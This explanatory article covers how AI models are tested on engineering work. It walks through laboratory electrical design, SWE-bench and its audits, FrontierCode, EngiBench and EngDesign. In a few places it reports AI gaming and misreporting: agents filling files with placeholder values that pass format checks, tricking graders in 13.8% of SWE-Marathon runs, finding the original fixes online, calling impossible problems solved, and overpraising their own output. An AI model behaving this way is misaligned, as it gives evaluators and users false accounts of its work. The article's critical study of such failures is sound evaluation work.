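# Testing AI on real-world engineering and on software engineering: what has and has not been measured

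## Engineering work and the ways of testing AI on it

Engineering is the design, building and maintenance of things that have to work. Software engineering produces and changes computer programs, while physical engineering produces structures, machines, circuits, industrial plants and the systems that serve them. AI models, mostly large language models that can write text and code and operate other programs, now take on tasks in both fields. Researchers and AI companies test how well the models do these tasks by using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can compare one model with another.

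AI has been tested far more on software engineering than on physical engineering, and the nature of the work explains much of the gap. Two ordinary jobs show the difference: sizing the cables and switchboards of a laboratory building, and fixing a bug that a user has reported.

### The laboratory's power supply

The job starts with a brief in which the client lists rooms and equipment, and the designer asks about whatever the list leaves out. NIH (2019), the US medical research agency, has the designers of its laboratories consult everyone concerned and work through questionnaires before design begins. The designer must then meet the codes on wiring, fire and safety. Several usually apply at once, and NIH tells its designers to follow the stricter one when two conflict.

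Next the designer estimates the load. At one laboratory at Grady Health, a hospital system in Atlanta, for example, the equipment would draw 190.5 kilovolt-amperes (kVA, a measure of electrical load) if it all ran at once. It rarely does, so the designer applies a reduction from the US National Electrical Code to equipment that plugs into ordinary sockets, and arrives at 155.4 kVA. A 15% allowance for general sockets and unknown future equipment brings the figure to 178.7 kVA, not counting lighting, heating and ventilation. The designer concludes from the totals that the electrical room must measure at least 16 by 20 feet.

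A cable has to carry its current without overheating. If one three-phase feeder (a main supply cable) at 480 volts supplied the whole 178.7 kVA, the current would be 178,700 ÷ (√3 × 480), or about 215 amperes. Voltage also drops along a cable in proportion to the current and the distance. An older volume of the Unified Facilities Criteria, the US military's building standards, allows a drop of 3% on the feeder and 5% on the feeder and branch circuit together. On a 480-volt feeder, 3% is 14.4 volts, and staying within that limit over a long run may require a thicker cable than the current alone would.

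For switchboards, the Unified Facilities Criteria's *UFC 3-520-01* lists further studies of power flow, short circuits and coordination (making sure that the circuit breaker nearest a fault trips first), and calls for designers to show every calculation. These calculations can affect one another. Under the Unified Facilities Criteria's *Electrical Engineering* (2015), even changing a breaker's setting can oblige the designer to recalculate arc flash, the burst of heat from an electrical fault that can burn a worker.

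The results go into drawings and schedules. A panel schedule is a table for one distribution board, and NIH (1996) wanted it to list the rating of each breaker, the load and room each circuit serves, and the number of spare breakers. A licensed engineer then reviews the package and signs it. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PLE*, a benchmark of complete engineering assignments, that this is done because design errors are costly and potentially catastrophic.

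No one buys copper until this stage. At Building 50, a research block on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, site work began in July 1997 and the first scientists moved in during April 2001. Construction cost $76.8 million. An outside consultant and a committee of NIH staff commissioned the building, which means they ran the installed systems to check that each performed as the contract required. The building was then in use for twenty years. I2SL's *Evaluating Laboratory Design* (2021), a case study from a non-profit for sustainable laboratories, reported average electricity use in 2010–20 of about 216,000 Btu per square foot a year, compared with a design forecast of 230,000.

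### The bug fix

A software job may take only an afternoon. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example of a login page that lets people in when they leave the password empty. Working from a user's report, a programmer reproduces the fault, finds the code responsible and changes it. Two small test programs then try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password value at all, and the page must refuse both. The programmer also runs the older tests, in case the repair has broken something else. Analysis tools scan the change for security holes, and a colleague reads it. The company then releases the change by copying files, the step that corresponds to construction in other engineering work.

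| | Laboratory power supply | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | An engineer's hours on paper; a share of a building budget once installed | Computer time |
| Speed of feedback | Quick for a calculation; years for the building in use | Usually minutes; longer for faults that only real users trigger |
| Who can check | A licensed engineer, then inspectors and a commissioning team | A test program, then another programmer |
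| Cost of an error | Fire, injury, lost power, or money spent on capacity that nobody needs | Anything from a nuisance to a data breach |
| Undoing it | New equipment and building work, often with rooms out of use | Restore the earlier version, though stolen data stays stolen |

Engineers never get feedback on some physical decisions. Checking an estimate of a laboratory's electrical load requires clipping meters to the wiring while the laboratory is occupied, usually for one to four weeks. HPAC Engineering's *Peak Laboratory Equipment Loads* gives such measurements for 39 laboratory spaces in nine buildings. In the biology laboratories, the peak load, averaged over short intervals, ranged from just over 1 watt per square foot to nearly 10. The momentary peak, which determines the size of the electrical system, is higher. Designers who work from equipment nameplates or past projects frequently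 guess too high. An oversized switchboard causes no trouble, so the error can go uncorrected for the life of the building.

A physical design also has no single right answer. EC&M's *Electrical Design for Research Facilities* calls for 25% to 40% spare capacity in panelboards near laboratories, because the research inside will change. GSA's *Standards for Sizing Equipment and Systems*, for US federal buildings, calls for 35% in switchboards. Han and colleagues point out that two wiring schedules can satisfy every code check while one costs over 20% more to install. A test that checks only whether a design meets code would score both the same.

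The contrast between physical and software engineering has limits. Physical engineers spend much of their day on calculations and drawings, and a computer can check a voltage drop as quickly as it can run a login test. Some software also controls machines, and a bug in it can cause physical damage.

### The vocabulary of testing

An agent is a model that works in steps, with tools, rather than answering one question and stopping. To fix the login bug, it opens files, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the tools, runs the steps and collects the output, and it affects the score. Han and colleagues ran one model, Claude Opus 5.5, in seven harnesses on the same 85 tasks, and its mean score ranged from 47.3% to 50.6%. The next-best model scored 48.3%, inside that range, so the choice of harness can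 change how models rank.

The grader decides the score, and it may be code, another AI model or a person. The two login tests are code. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they check only what their author thought of. A judge model can assess whether the repaired code is readable, though it may give a different verdict on a second run. Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive. An agent should not grade its own work. In separate work on harness design, Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre.

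Contamination and saturation can make a benchmark less useful as it ages. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers are in the data that trained the model. SWE-bench Verified, which draws its tasks from problem reports in popular Python projects, is exposed to contamination because the original fixes are on the public web, and a model may recall a fix instead of working it out. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Han and colleagues report that the best agent on Frontier-Eng, a set of 47 engineering optimisation problems, already beats the baseline solution on 97.9% of tasks, which leaves almost no room for a stronger agent to score higher on that measure.

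### Five kinds of test

Tests of engineering ability fall into five kinds: questions, self-contained design problems, complete assignments, built prototypes and systems in service. Each kind is closer to engineering practice than the one before, and takes longer or costs more to run.

Some tests ask questions that have a stored answer, such as how much current a copper cable of a given thickness may carry, or how many volts 215 amperes will lose over 80 metres of it. A correct reply shows that the model knows the rule, or can do the calculation once someone else has identified the problem and supplied the numbers. Such questions don't test whether the model would notice, in the middle of a real project, that voltage drop was the main concern.

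A self-contained design problem includes all the information needed to produce a design. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects 101 such problems. One of its examples is a controller that regulates the temperature of a stirred tank. Because infinitely many controllers would work, the grader simulates the tank with the values the model chose and measures how well the temperature settles, rather than comparing the design with a stored answer. A pass shows that the design works in the simulator, under requirements already written out. The test doesn't check whether the simulator matches the real tank, or whether the model could have extracted the requirements from a client's documents.

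In a complete assignment, the model gets a request and a folder of project documents, as a working engineer would, and must produce a finished file. One job in Han and colleagues' benchmark, much like the laboratory's, is to size low-voltage switchboards, cable trays and 32 circuits. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on eight building-engineering projects that engineers had already completed, most of them in building operation and control. Passing such a test is evidence that a model can turn raw material into something an engineer might send out.

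A benchmark score is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons that came up in the Buildrix trials. When a weather-data service was unavailable, nine runs filled the required files with placeholder values, and the files still passed the format checks and earned 50 points out of 100. The wording of the request also affected scores. Agents averaged 27 points when they worked from the engineers' first requests. The average on the same projects rose to 75 after a reviewing model questioned the engineers about every gap in those requests, which took a median of 65 minutes. Most benchmarks supply requests that have already been clarified, so their scores don't measure whether an agent can find out what the client wants, which a designer has to do.

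Building and measuring a prototype answers questions that no file can, though a pass means only that this one copy worked under the test conditions. The deliverable of a bug fix is the working product itself, so a grader that runs the repaired program is testing the real thing, and this takes only some computer time. An electrical design is delivered as a set of documents, so the product has to be built before it can be tested. An agent's attempt at a Buildrix task cost 58 cents on average, whereas a prototype needs materials, a workshop and a person with instruments.

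Even a good physical test may miss problems that appear in use. Building 50 opened with energy-recovery wheels, rotating disks that transfer heat and moisture between outgoing and incoming air. During design, NIH had compared the lifetime costs of every type of energy recovery, and the wheels came out best. In August 2001 the manufacturer tested them in the building and confirmed that the carry-over of contaminants into the fresh air stayed below the limit of 0.045%. According to I2SL, the equipment did not work as planned once in use. NIH removed it and later disallowed energy recovery systems in its laboratory buildings.

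Clients care most about evidence from systems in service, because a pass there means that the system worked for its users, in real weather and with real maintenance. But it is hard to tell why a system did well. When I2SL set out to compare Building 50's performance with its design, the energy records for 2001–09 had been lost, and the electricity figures for 2017–20 were unreliable because they were identical every year. By then, NIH had renovated all of the laboratories in some way. Local cooling degree days, which engineers use to estimate cooling demand, had more than doubled, from 1,137 in the design to 2,491. A good result after these changes may owe as much to later replacements as to the original engineers' work, and it comes from a single building. The delay is also a problem for testing AI, because a building takes years to produce a useful record and companies replace their models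 within months.

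## Reading a software-engineering benchmark score

AI companies usually sum up a model's software ability as one percentage, the share of a benchmark's tasks that the model passed. What the percentage means depends on where the tasks came from and what the grader counted as a pass. Many of the best-known scores come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, or from later benchmarks that use the same method.

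### Making and scoring a SWE-bench task

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which also stores every earlier version. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, users report bugs or ask for features by opening issues. Someone with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. The maintainers then decide whether to merge the change into the main code. After a merge that includes tests, the project's history contains the material for a benchmark problem: a description of the problem, the code before and after the fix, and tests that distinguish the two versions.

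For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran each request's tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept the request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. The remaining 2,294 requests became the benchmark's tasks.

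OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a well-made example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and returns a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. Across the benchmark, issues average 195 words and projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the model has to work out which file to change.

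The harness applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. In the SymPy task, the new test gives `kernS` the same text and checks that it returns the right expression.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the original fix. They check that the patch has not broken something else, and the median task has 51 of them.

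The model passes a task only if every test in both sets passes, with no partial credit. In about 60% of the original tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the issue is fixed.

In 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, partly because many of them were unfair. In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 developers to examine 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3%. It then assembled SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks contributed to the increase.

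Most of the tasks in Verified are small. The developers estimated that fewer than 10% would take an experienced programmer over an hour, and 161 of the 500 need only one or two lines changed. Even so, AI companies used Verified as their standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had a score of 95.5%, according to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's documentation.

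### OpenAI's audit of Verified

By then OpenAI had already stopped reporting the benchmark, a decision it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The company had selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a skilled human.

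The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks in the audit. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share of flawed tasks may be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified tasks were flawed.

Mythos 5's score of 95.5% leaves only about 22 failures. Even if all of them were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered close to impossible, the model must have passed about 60 of those tasks. Memory is a likelier explanation for most of these passes than lucky guesses at unstated requirements, which could explain a few. OpenAI had noticed something similar in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning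 shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the web framework Django.

OpenAI tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 wrote out a fix from a short hint. This shows that all three had seen some of the answers in training, but the test did not measure how many points each gained from it. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro.

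### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to have harder tasks, with answers less likely to be in training data. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, and the original fixes average 107 lines across four files. They used public code only if its licence might deter companies from training on it, and bought private code from startups. They published 731 tasks, kept 858 back to check for overfitting, and reserved 276 from the startups' code.

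Deng and colleagues also wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would call. This should reduce the number of correct solutions that the tests reject. But, as they acknowledge, it also means that their scores measure how well a model carries out a detailed specification rather than how well it resolves ambiguity, which is part of a software engineer's job.

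Scores were much lower on the startups' private code. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startup tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. The startups' code may be harder to work with, or the models may have seen the public projects in training, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the rise may come from better harnesses and settings, since Deng and colleagues list a model at 43.6% in their own early results. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public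 set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1% of the public set). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

### Four ways a task can be broken

OpenAI sorted most of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro into four types. The older SWE-bench tasks have the same types of flaws and include clear examples.

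Some tests are too strict because they depend on details that a correct solution doesn't need. One Verified task asks for type information to appear in the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails.

In other tasks, the prompt leaves out something that the tests require. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue described and then failed on the other two.

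A prompt can also mislead the model. In a task from the original SWE-bench, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a setting called `copy` has no effect. The obvious fix is to make the setting work, but the maintainers decided to phase it out. The test therefore expects a warning that `copy` will be removed, in the exact words the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see.

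The last type is low coverage, where the tests check too little and an incomplete fix can pass. If the tests for the login bug tried only an empty password, for example, a patch could pass and still let in anyone who sent no password at all. For 9.4% of Pro's public tasks, low coverage was the problem OpenAI's human reviewers chose most often, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

Low test coverage makes scores too high. The other flaws make scores too low, unless the model already knows the answer and can pass from memory. The net effect on a given score is therefore hard to predict.

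### What 80.3% can mean

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is 587 passes. If the human reviewers were right that 249 of the tasks are broken, only 482 are sound. Even if the model passed all 482, the other 105 passes were on broken tasks.

The pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. It is 70% if the model passed all 249 broken tasks, which leaves 587 − 249 = 338 passes on the 482 sound ones, and 100% if it passed every sound task. For any benchmark with N tasks, B of them broken, and a model with P passes, the pass rate on the sound tasks lies between (P − B) ÷ (N − B) and P ÷ (N − B), with limits of 0% and 100%. Using the AI-assisted review's count of 200 broken tasks, the lower limit rises only to 73%.

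Low coverage also cannot account for all 105 passes. The reviewers chose it as the main problem in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes were on tasks with a different main problem, such as a test for something the prompt never mentions. To pass such a test, the model may have inferred the missing detail from nearby code, guessed it or remembered it.

Broken tasks also affect comparisons between models. R&D World reports 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5, a difference of about 159 tasks. There are 249 broken tasks, so they could in theory account for the whole gap. A gap of 22 points probably reflects some real difference in ability, but a buyer can learn very little from a gap of two or three points on this benchmark.

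### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Even when the tests are sound, a project might not accept a patch that passes them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has studied this difference twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's work passed all the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

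METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch acceptable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four patches.

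The second study was larger and used real maintainers. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Because reviewers disagree with one another and standards change, METR treated 68% as the most that any model could be expected to achieve, so an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%.

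After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average when graded by maintainers than when graded by the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem in the issue. These last two are real faults that the benchmark's tests had missed.

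The 2025 patches fared worse partly because the jobs were bigger. The original fixes in that study averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the second study, where the maintainers also agreed to overlook missing tests. Both studies probably understate what an agent can do in normal use, because the agent had only one attempt at each patch, whereas a human programmer can usually revise work after a review. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for models of late 2026.

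### Scores in late 2026

Some newer benchmarks include maintainers' judgement in the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. Hidden tests check that the patch works, further automatic checks look for changes to unrelated files, and a judge model assesses code quality. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code would not have caught the bug.

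For each task, the maintainer labels some criteria as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted share of the points. The headline figure is an average of these scores, so it can be lower than the proportion of patches that pass every blocker.

Some of the blockers are debatable. One task asks for a new function to print all warnings in a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Many reviewers would ask for a correction, but not all would reject the patch.

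FrontierCode scores started much lower than those on Pro. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 reached 29.3% in June 2026, when it scored about 80% on Pro. Stricter grading explains only part of the difference, because the FrontierCode figure appears to cover the 50 hardest tasks.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its comparison with rival models included FrontierCode 2.0, a revised version, and another coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported these scores:

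| Model | Developer | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 41.1% | 61.2% |

Anthropic chose which tests to include, and the models did not all run under the same conditions. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. A higher setting lets a model use more computation on each task, but it does not always raise the score. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one level down. At a lower setting, it cost $6.72 per task and roughly matched Claude Opus 5.5, which cost $12.82 per task at its own maximum even though its price per word is half of Fable's.

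Very long tasks were still difficult for agents in mid-2026. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks on which agents processed an average of 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

### A checklist for reading a score

1. Find the exact version and subset. On the first release of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so Fable's move from 29.3% to 49.1% does not measure its improvement.

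2. Count the tasks. On a 20-task benchmark, one task is worth five points. With 731 tasks and a score near 80%, chance in the selection of tasks alone gives a margin of about three points either way.

3. Find out what counts as a pass. If the grader only runs tests, expect maintainers to reject some of the work that passes. If a rubric is involved, check whether the figure is a pass rate or an average mark.

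4. Look for an independent audit. If there is one, put its count of broken tasks into the formula above. If there isn't, remember that both SWE-bench Verified and Pro had human checks before release and still contained many broken tasks.

5. Ask whether the model could have seen the answers in training. Scores on private tasks, or on issues more recent than the model's training data, are better evidence than scores on old public ones.

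6. Ask whether the agent could look up the answer during the test. In METR's 2025 study, agents sometimes found the original fix on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. A project's own history can also contain the fix, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes a change to Pro's test environment to prevent agents from reading it there. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the benchmark gives zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet. Agents may also try to trick the grader, as they did in 13.8% of runs on SWE-Marathon.

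7. Check the harness, the effort setting, the number of attempts and the cost. In 2024, GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness.

8. See who built the benchmark and who ran it. Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps its tasks private, which limits contamination but also makes it harder for outsiders to check them. Model developers often run the tests on their own models and decide which results to publish.

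9. Compare the tasks with the work you need done. A SWE-bench score covers changes to existing code from a written request, and it is not direct evidence about physical engineering.

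## Testing engineering knowledge and self-contained design problems

Question sets and self-contained design problems are the cheapest direct evidence of a model's ability in physical engineering. A buyer can use a question set to check whether a model has a field's basic knowledge, or whether a new version has lost any of it. A small design problem is a good test for work that has fixed requirements and a simulator engineers already trust, such as tuning a controller. Neither tests whether the model could have defined the problem itself.

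### EngiBench's three levels

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, sorted engineering problems into three levels and illustrated each with a drone.

- Level 1 needs one formula. A drone draws 200 watts for 30 minutes, and the model must give the energy used, which is 200 × 1,800 seconds = 360,000 joules.
- Level 2 needs several steps but still has one right answer. A drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, drawing 180 watts on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. Can a battery of 8,000 milliamp-hours at 11.1 volts support the trip? Each half takes six minutes, so the trip uses 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours. The battery holds 88.8, so it can.
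- Level 3 is open-ended. The model must design a drone delivery system for a city, balance range, payload and cost, and justify its choices.

Most of the problems in EngiBench were not originally engineering problems. Zhou and colleagues took those in Levels 1 and 2 from university courses and public tests, many of them mathematical, and used a language model to help pick out the ones that need engineering knowledge. The 43 problems in Level 3 come from mathematical modelling contests. In one, a sheep farm must allocate its pens without knowing how many lambs will be born. Han and colleagues count only 143 of EngiBench's 1,760 problems as professional electrical, civil, structural or mechanical engineering.

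At the first two levels, a judge model compares the reply with a stored answer and allows a 2% difference in complex calculations. It may accept the right number without its unit, though an engineer checking a cable schedule would not. At Level 3, the grader scores four abilities out of ten each: picking out the relevant information, applying specialist knowledge, weighing competing aims and allowing for uncertainty. Reviewers with doctoral-level expertise then checked the results.

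The best of the 16 models in the 2025 trials scored about 7.0 at Level 3, against 8.58 for humans, who were a demanding comparison. For the original problems, Zhou and colleagues used award-winning contest entries, and they based the rubric on the contests' own marking standards, so judges had in effect already selected those entries for scoring well. Top students answered the reworded problems. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how a typical practising engineer would compare. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also now well out of date.

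A more useful part of the work for anyone commissioning a test is the set of rewritten questions. Zhou and colleagues changed the wording or numbers of each problem, then made a version that supplied the necessary formulas, and another that removed the engineering and left only the mathematics. Average accuracy at Level 2 went as follows:

| Version of the problem | Average accuracy, 16 models |
|---|---|
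| Original | 66.6% |
| Reworded or renumbered | 61.6% |
| With formulas and constants supplied | 68.6% |
| Mathematics only | 79.2% |

Supplying the formulas raised scores by 7 points over the reworded version, and removing the engineering context raised them by almost 11 more. These models had more trouble working out which calculation a problem needed than remembering the formula. The stronger models' scores varied much less across versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.2 points from rewording and gained 2.4 from the formulas, so comparing versions this way may reveal little about a current leading model.

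### Diagrams and rule books

EngiBench uses only text, but engineers get much of their information from drawings. EEE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Li, Zhong and colleagues, contains electrical and electronics questions with pictures such as circuit diagrams. Correct arithmetic cannot make up for misreading how two components connect, so diagram reading is worth testing separately.

DesignQA, which Doris and colleagues published in the same year, tests how well a model can use the rule document of Formula SAE, a competition in which students build a racing car. Some questions require the model to find and quote a rule, and others require it to judge from images whether a design complies.

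For the laboratory's power supply, the equivalent skills would be reading a breaker's rating off a panel schedule and finding the clause on voltage drop. Both are necessary, but the test specifies which document matters, whereas the laboratory's designer has to work that out.

### Question scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Han and colleagues cited scores above 80% on EngiBench Level 2 as a sign that the benchmark was nearly saturated. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already passed 80% in the original 2025 trials, so 80% is a minimum for today's leading models and does not measure their progress.

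Newer questions give a better idea of what current models can do. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports results on 52 standard engineering problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 52, while the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 13. On 25 harder problems, 14 models had scores that ranged from 0 to 25, and seven of them scored 22 or higher. Question sets can still separate weak models from strong ones, but they have trouble ranking the best models, because a score of 23 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 75% to 98%.

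Models that solved nearly all the standard problems still differed in whether they rejected problems with a flawed premise. Some noticed that a problem was impossible and reported it as solved anyway. Grading against an ordinary answer key doesn't detect this fault because every question on the key has an answer. In practice, the fault could be worse than a wrong calculation, since a client who asks for something impossible needs to know that before anyone orders equipment.

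Low scores need checking too, because the benchmark may be at fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six physics benchmarks and found faults in all of them. Of the error cases they audited, 63% came from errors in the benchmarks rather than in the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected questions within four attempts. The study covered only physics, but engineering benchmarks rely on the same kind of answer key.

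### EngDesign

Guo and colleagues built EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 self-contained design problems. Each task has a description of what to design, a rubric worth 100 points, a program that evaluates the design, and a reference design that meets every requirement, which proves that the task is possible. The benchmark has 473 separately graded items, an average of about 4.7 per task.

Graduate students and researchers proposed the tasks. A language model checked that each description contained enough information, and reviewers worked through the task with its author. Faculty members in the field then judged whether the task was sound. Descriptions average about 780 tokens, and 23 tasks include images.

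For 34 tasks, the grader needs specialist software such as MATLAB, which simulates control systems, or Cadence, which simulates circuits. A buyer without the licences can run only the other 67 tasks, which leave out all the analogue circuits and most of the control problems.

The 2025 trials covered 12 models, with three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall pass rate, 34.4%. The last column below gives the best result among the ten models that could process images and so attempted every task.

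| Domain | Tasks | Tasks needing licensed software | o3 pass rate | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 18 | 11 | 35% | 35% |
| Signal processing | 18 | 7 | 41% | 41% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 4 | 21% | 47% |
| Structures | 13 | 6 | 31% | 50% |
| Robotics | 10 | 0 | 63% | 69% |
| Operating systems | 8 | 0 | 25% | 38% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Analogue circuits | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
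| Computer architecture | 5 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

These results are out of date as a measure of ability, but they still show that an overall score can hide a weakness in one domain. The model that ranked first overall had less than half the success rate of the best model on digital hardware. A buyer interested in one domain should check the results for that domain and note how few tasks they are based on.

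EngDesign also includes some domains closer to software, such as operating systems. Han and colleagues classify only 13 of its 101 tasks as professional physical engineering. Their definition is narrow, since a circuit or a machine controller is also a physical product, but EngDesign has little to do with buildings or plants by any definition.

### One task from prompt to score

The stirred tank problem from EngDesign is an example of how the grading works. The numbers and marks here are illustrative, but the steps follow Guo and colleagues' method.

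A problem might describe a heated tank in which each extra percentage point of heater power eventually raises the temperature by 2 °C, with 63% of that rise occurring in the first ten minutes. The model receives these facts in a prompt and must design a controller that raises the temperature by 10 °C. The temperature must come within 2% of the target change in eight minutes and stay there, without overshooting by more than 5%. The phase margin, which indicates how far the control loop is from oscillating, must be at least 60 degrees.

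The model returns its reasoning and, separately, a form with named fields, which here hold two numbers. The proportional gain sets how much power the controller adds for each degree of remaining error, and the integral gain sets how fast it adds more power while the error lasts. The grader runs the simulation with these two numbers and does not use the reasoning.

Suppose the model answers 2.5 and 0. The heater then responds only to the remaining error, so its power falls as the tank warms. The temperature rise settles at (2 × 2.5) ÷ (1 + 2 × 2.5), or five-sixths, of the intended 10 °C, which is about 8.3 °C. The controller earns 20 marks each for being stable, not overshooting and having a phase margin of about 101 degrees, but it gets none of the 40 marks for reaching the target in time, so it scores 60.

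If the model answers 2.5 and 0.25 per minute, the controller keeps adding power until the error disappears. After t minutes the temperature has risen by 10 × (1 − e^(−t/2)) °C, and it comes within 2% of the target rise after 7.8 minutes. It does not overshoot, and the phase margin is 90 degrees, so the design scores 100 and passes.

The first answer gets 60 marks but counts as zero in the pass rate. The pass rate is usually more informative for a buyer, because a tank that stops 1.7 °C short does not meet the specification. The average mark is better for showing whether a weak model is improving.

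The grader would miss a weakness in the passing design unless the grader's author had included the heater's power limit. When the target rises by 10 °C, the controller immediately calls for 2.5 × 10 = 25 extra percentage points of heater power. If the real heater has only 15 to spare, the tank will warm more slowly than the simulation predicts.

### Typical failures and second attempts

Guo and colleagues read the failed answers of three models and labelled the causes. Missing specialist knowledge and violations of stated constraints together caused roughly 55% to 67% of the failures. Another 25% to 30% came from reusing a textbook solution that did not fit the task or from inventing facts, such as an equation with no basis. Arithmetic errors accounted for at most 9%, so a test made up of calculations would have missed most of these problems.

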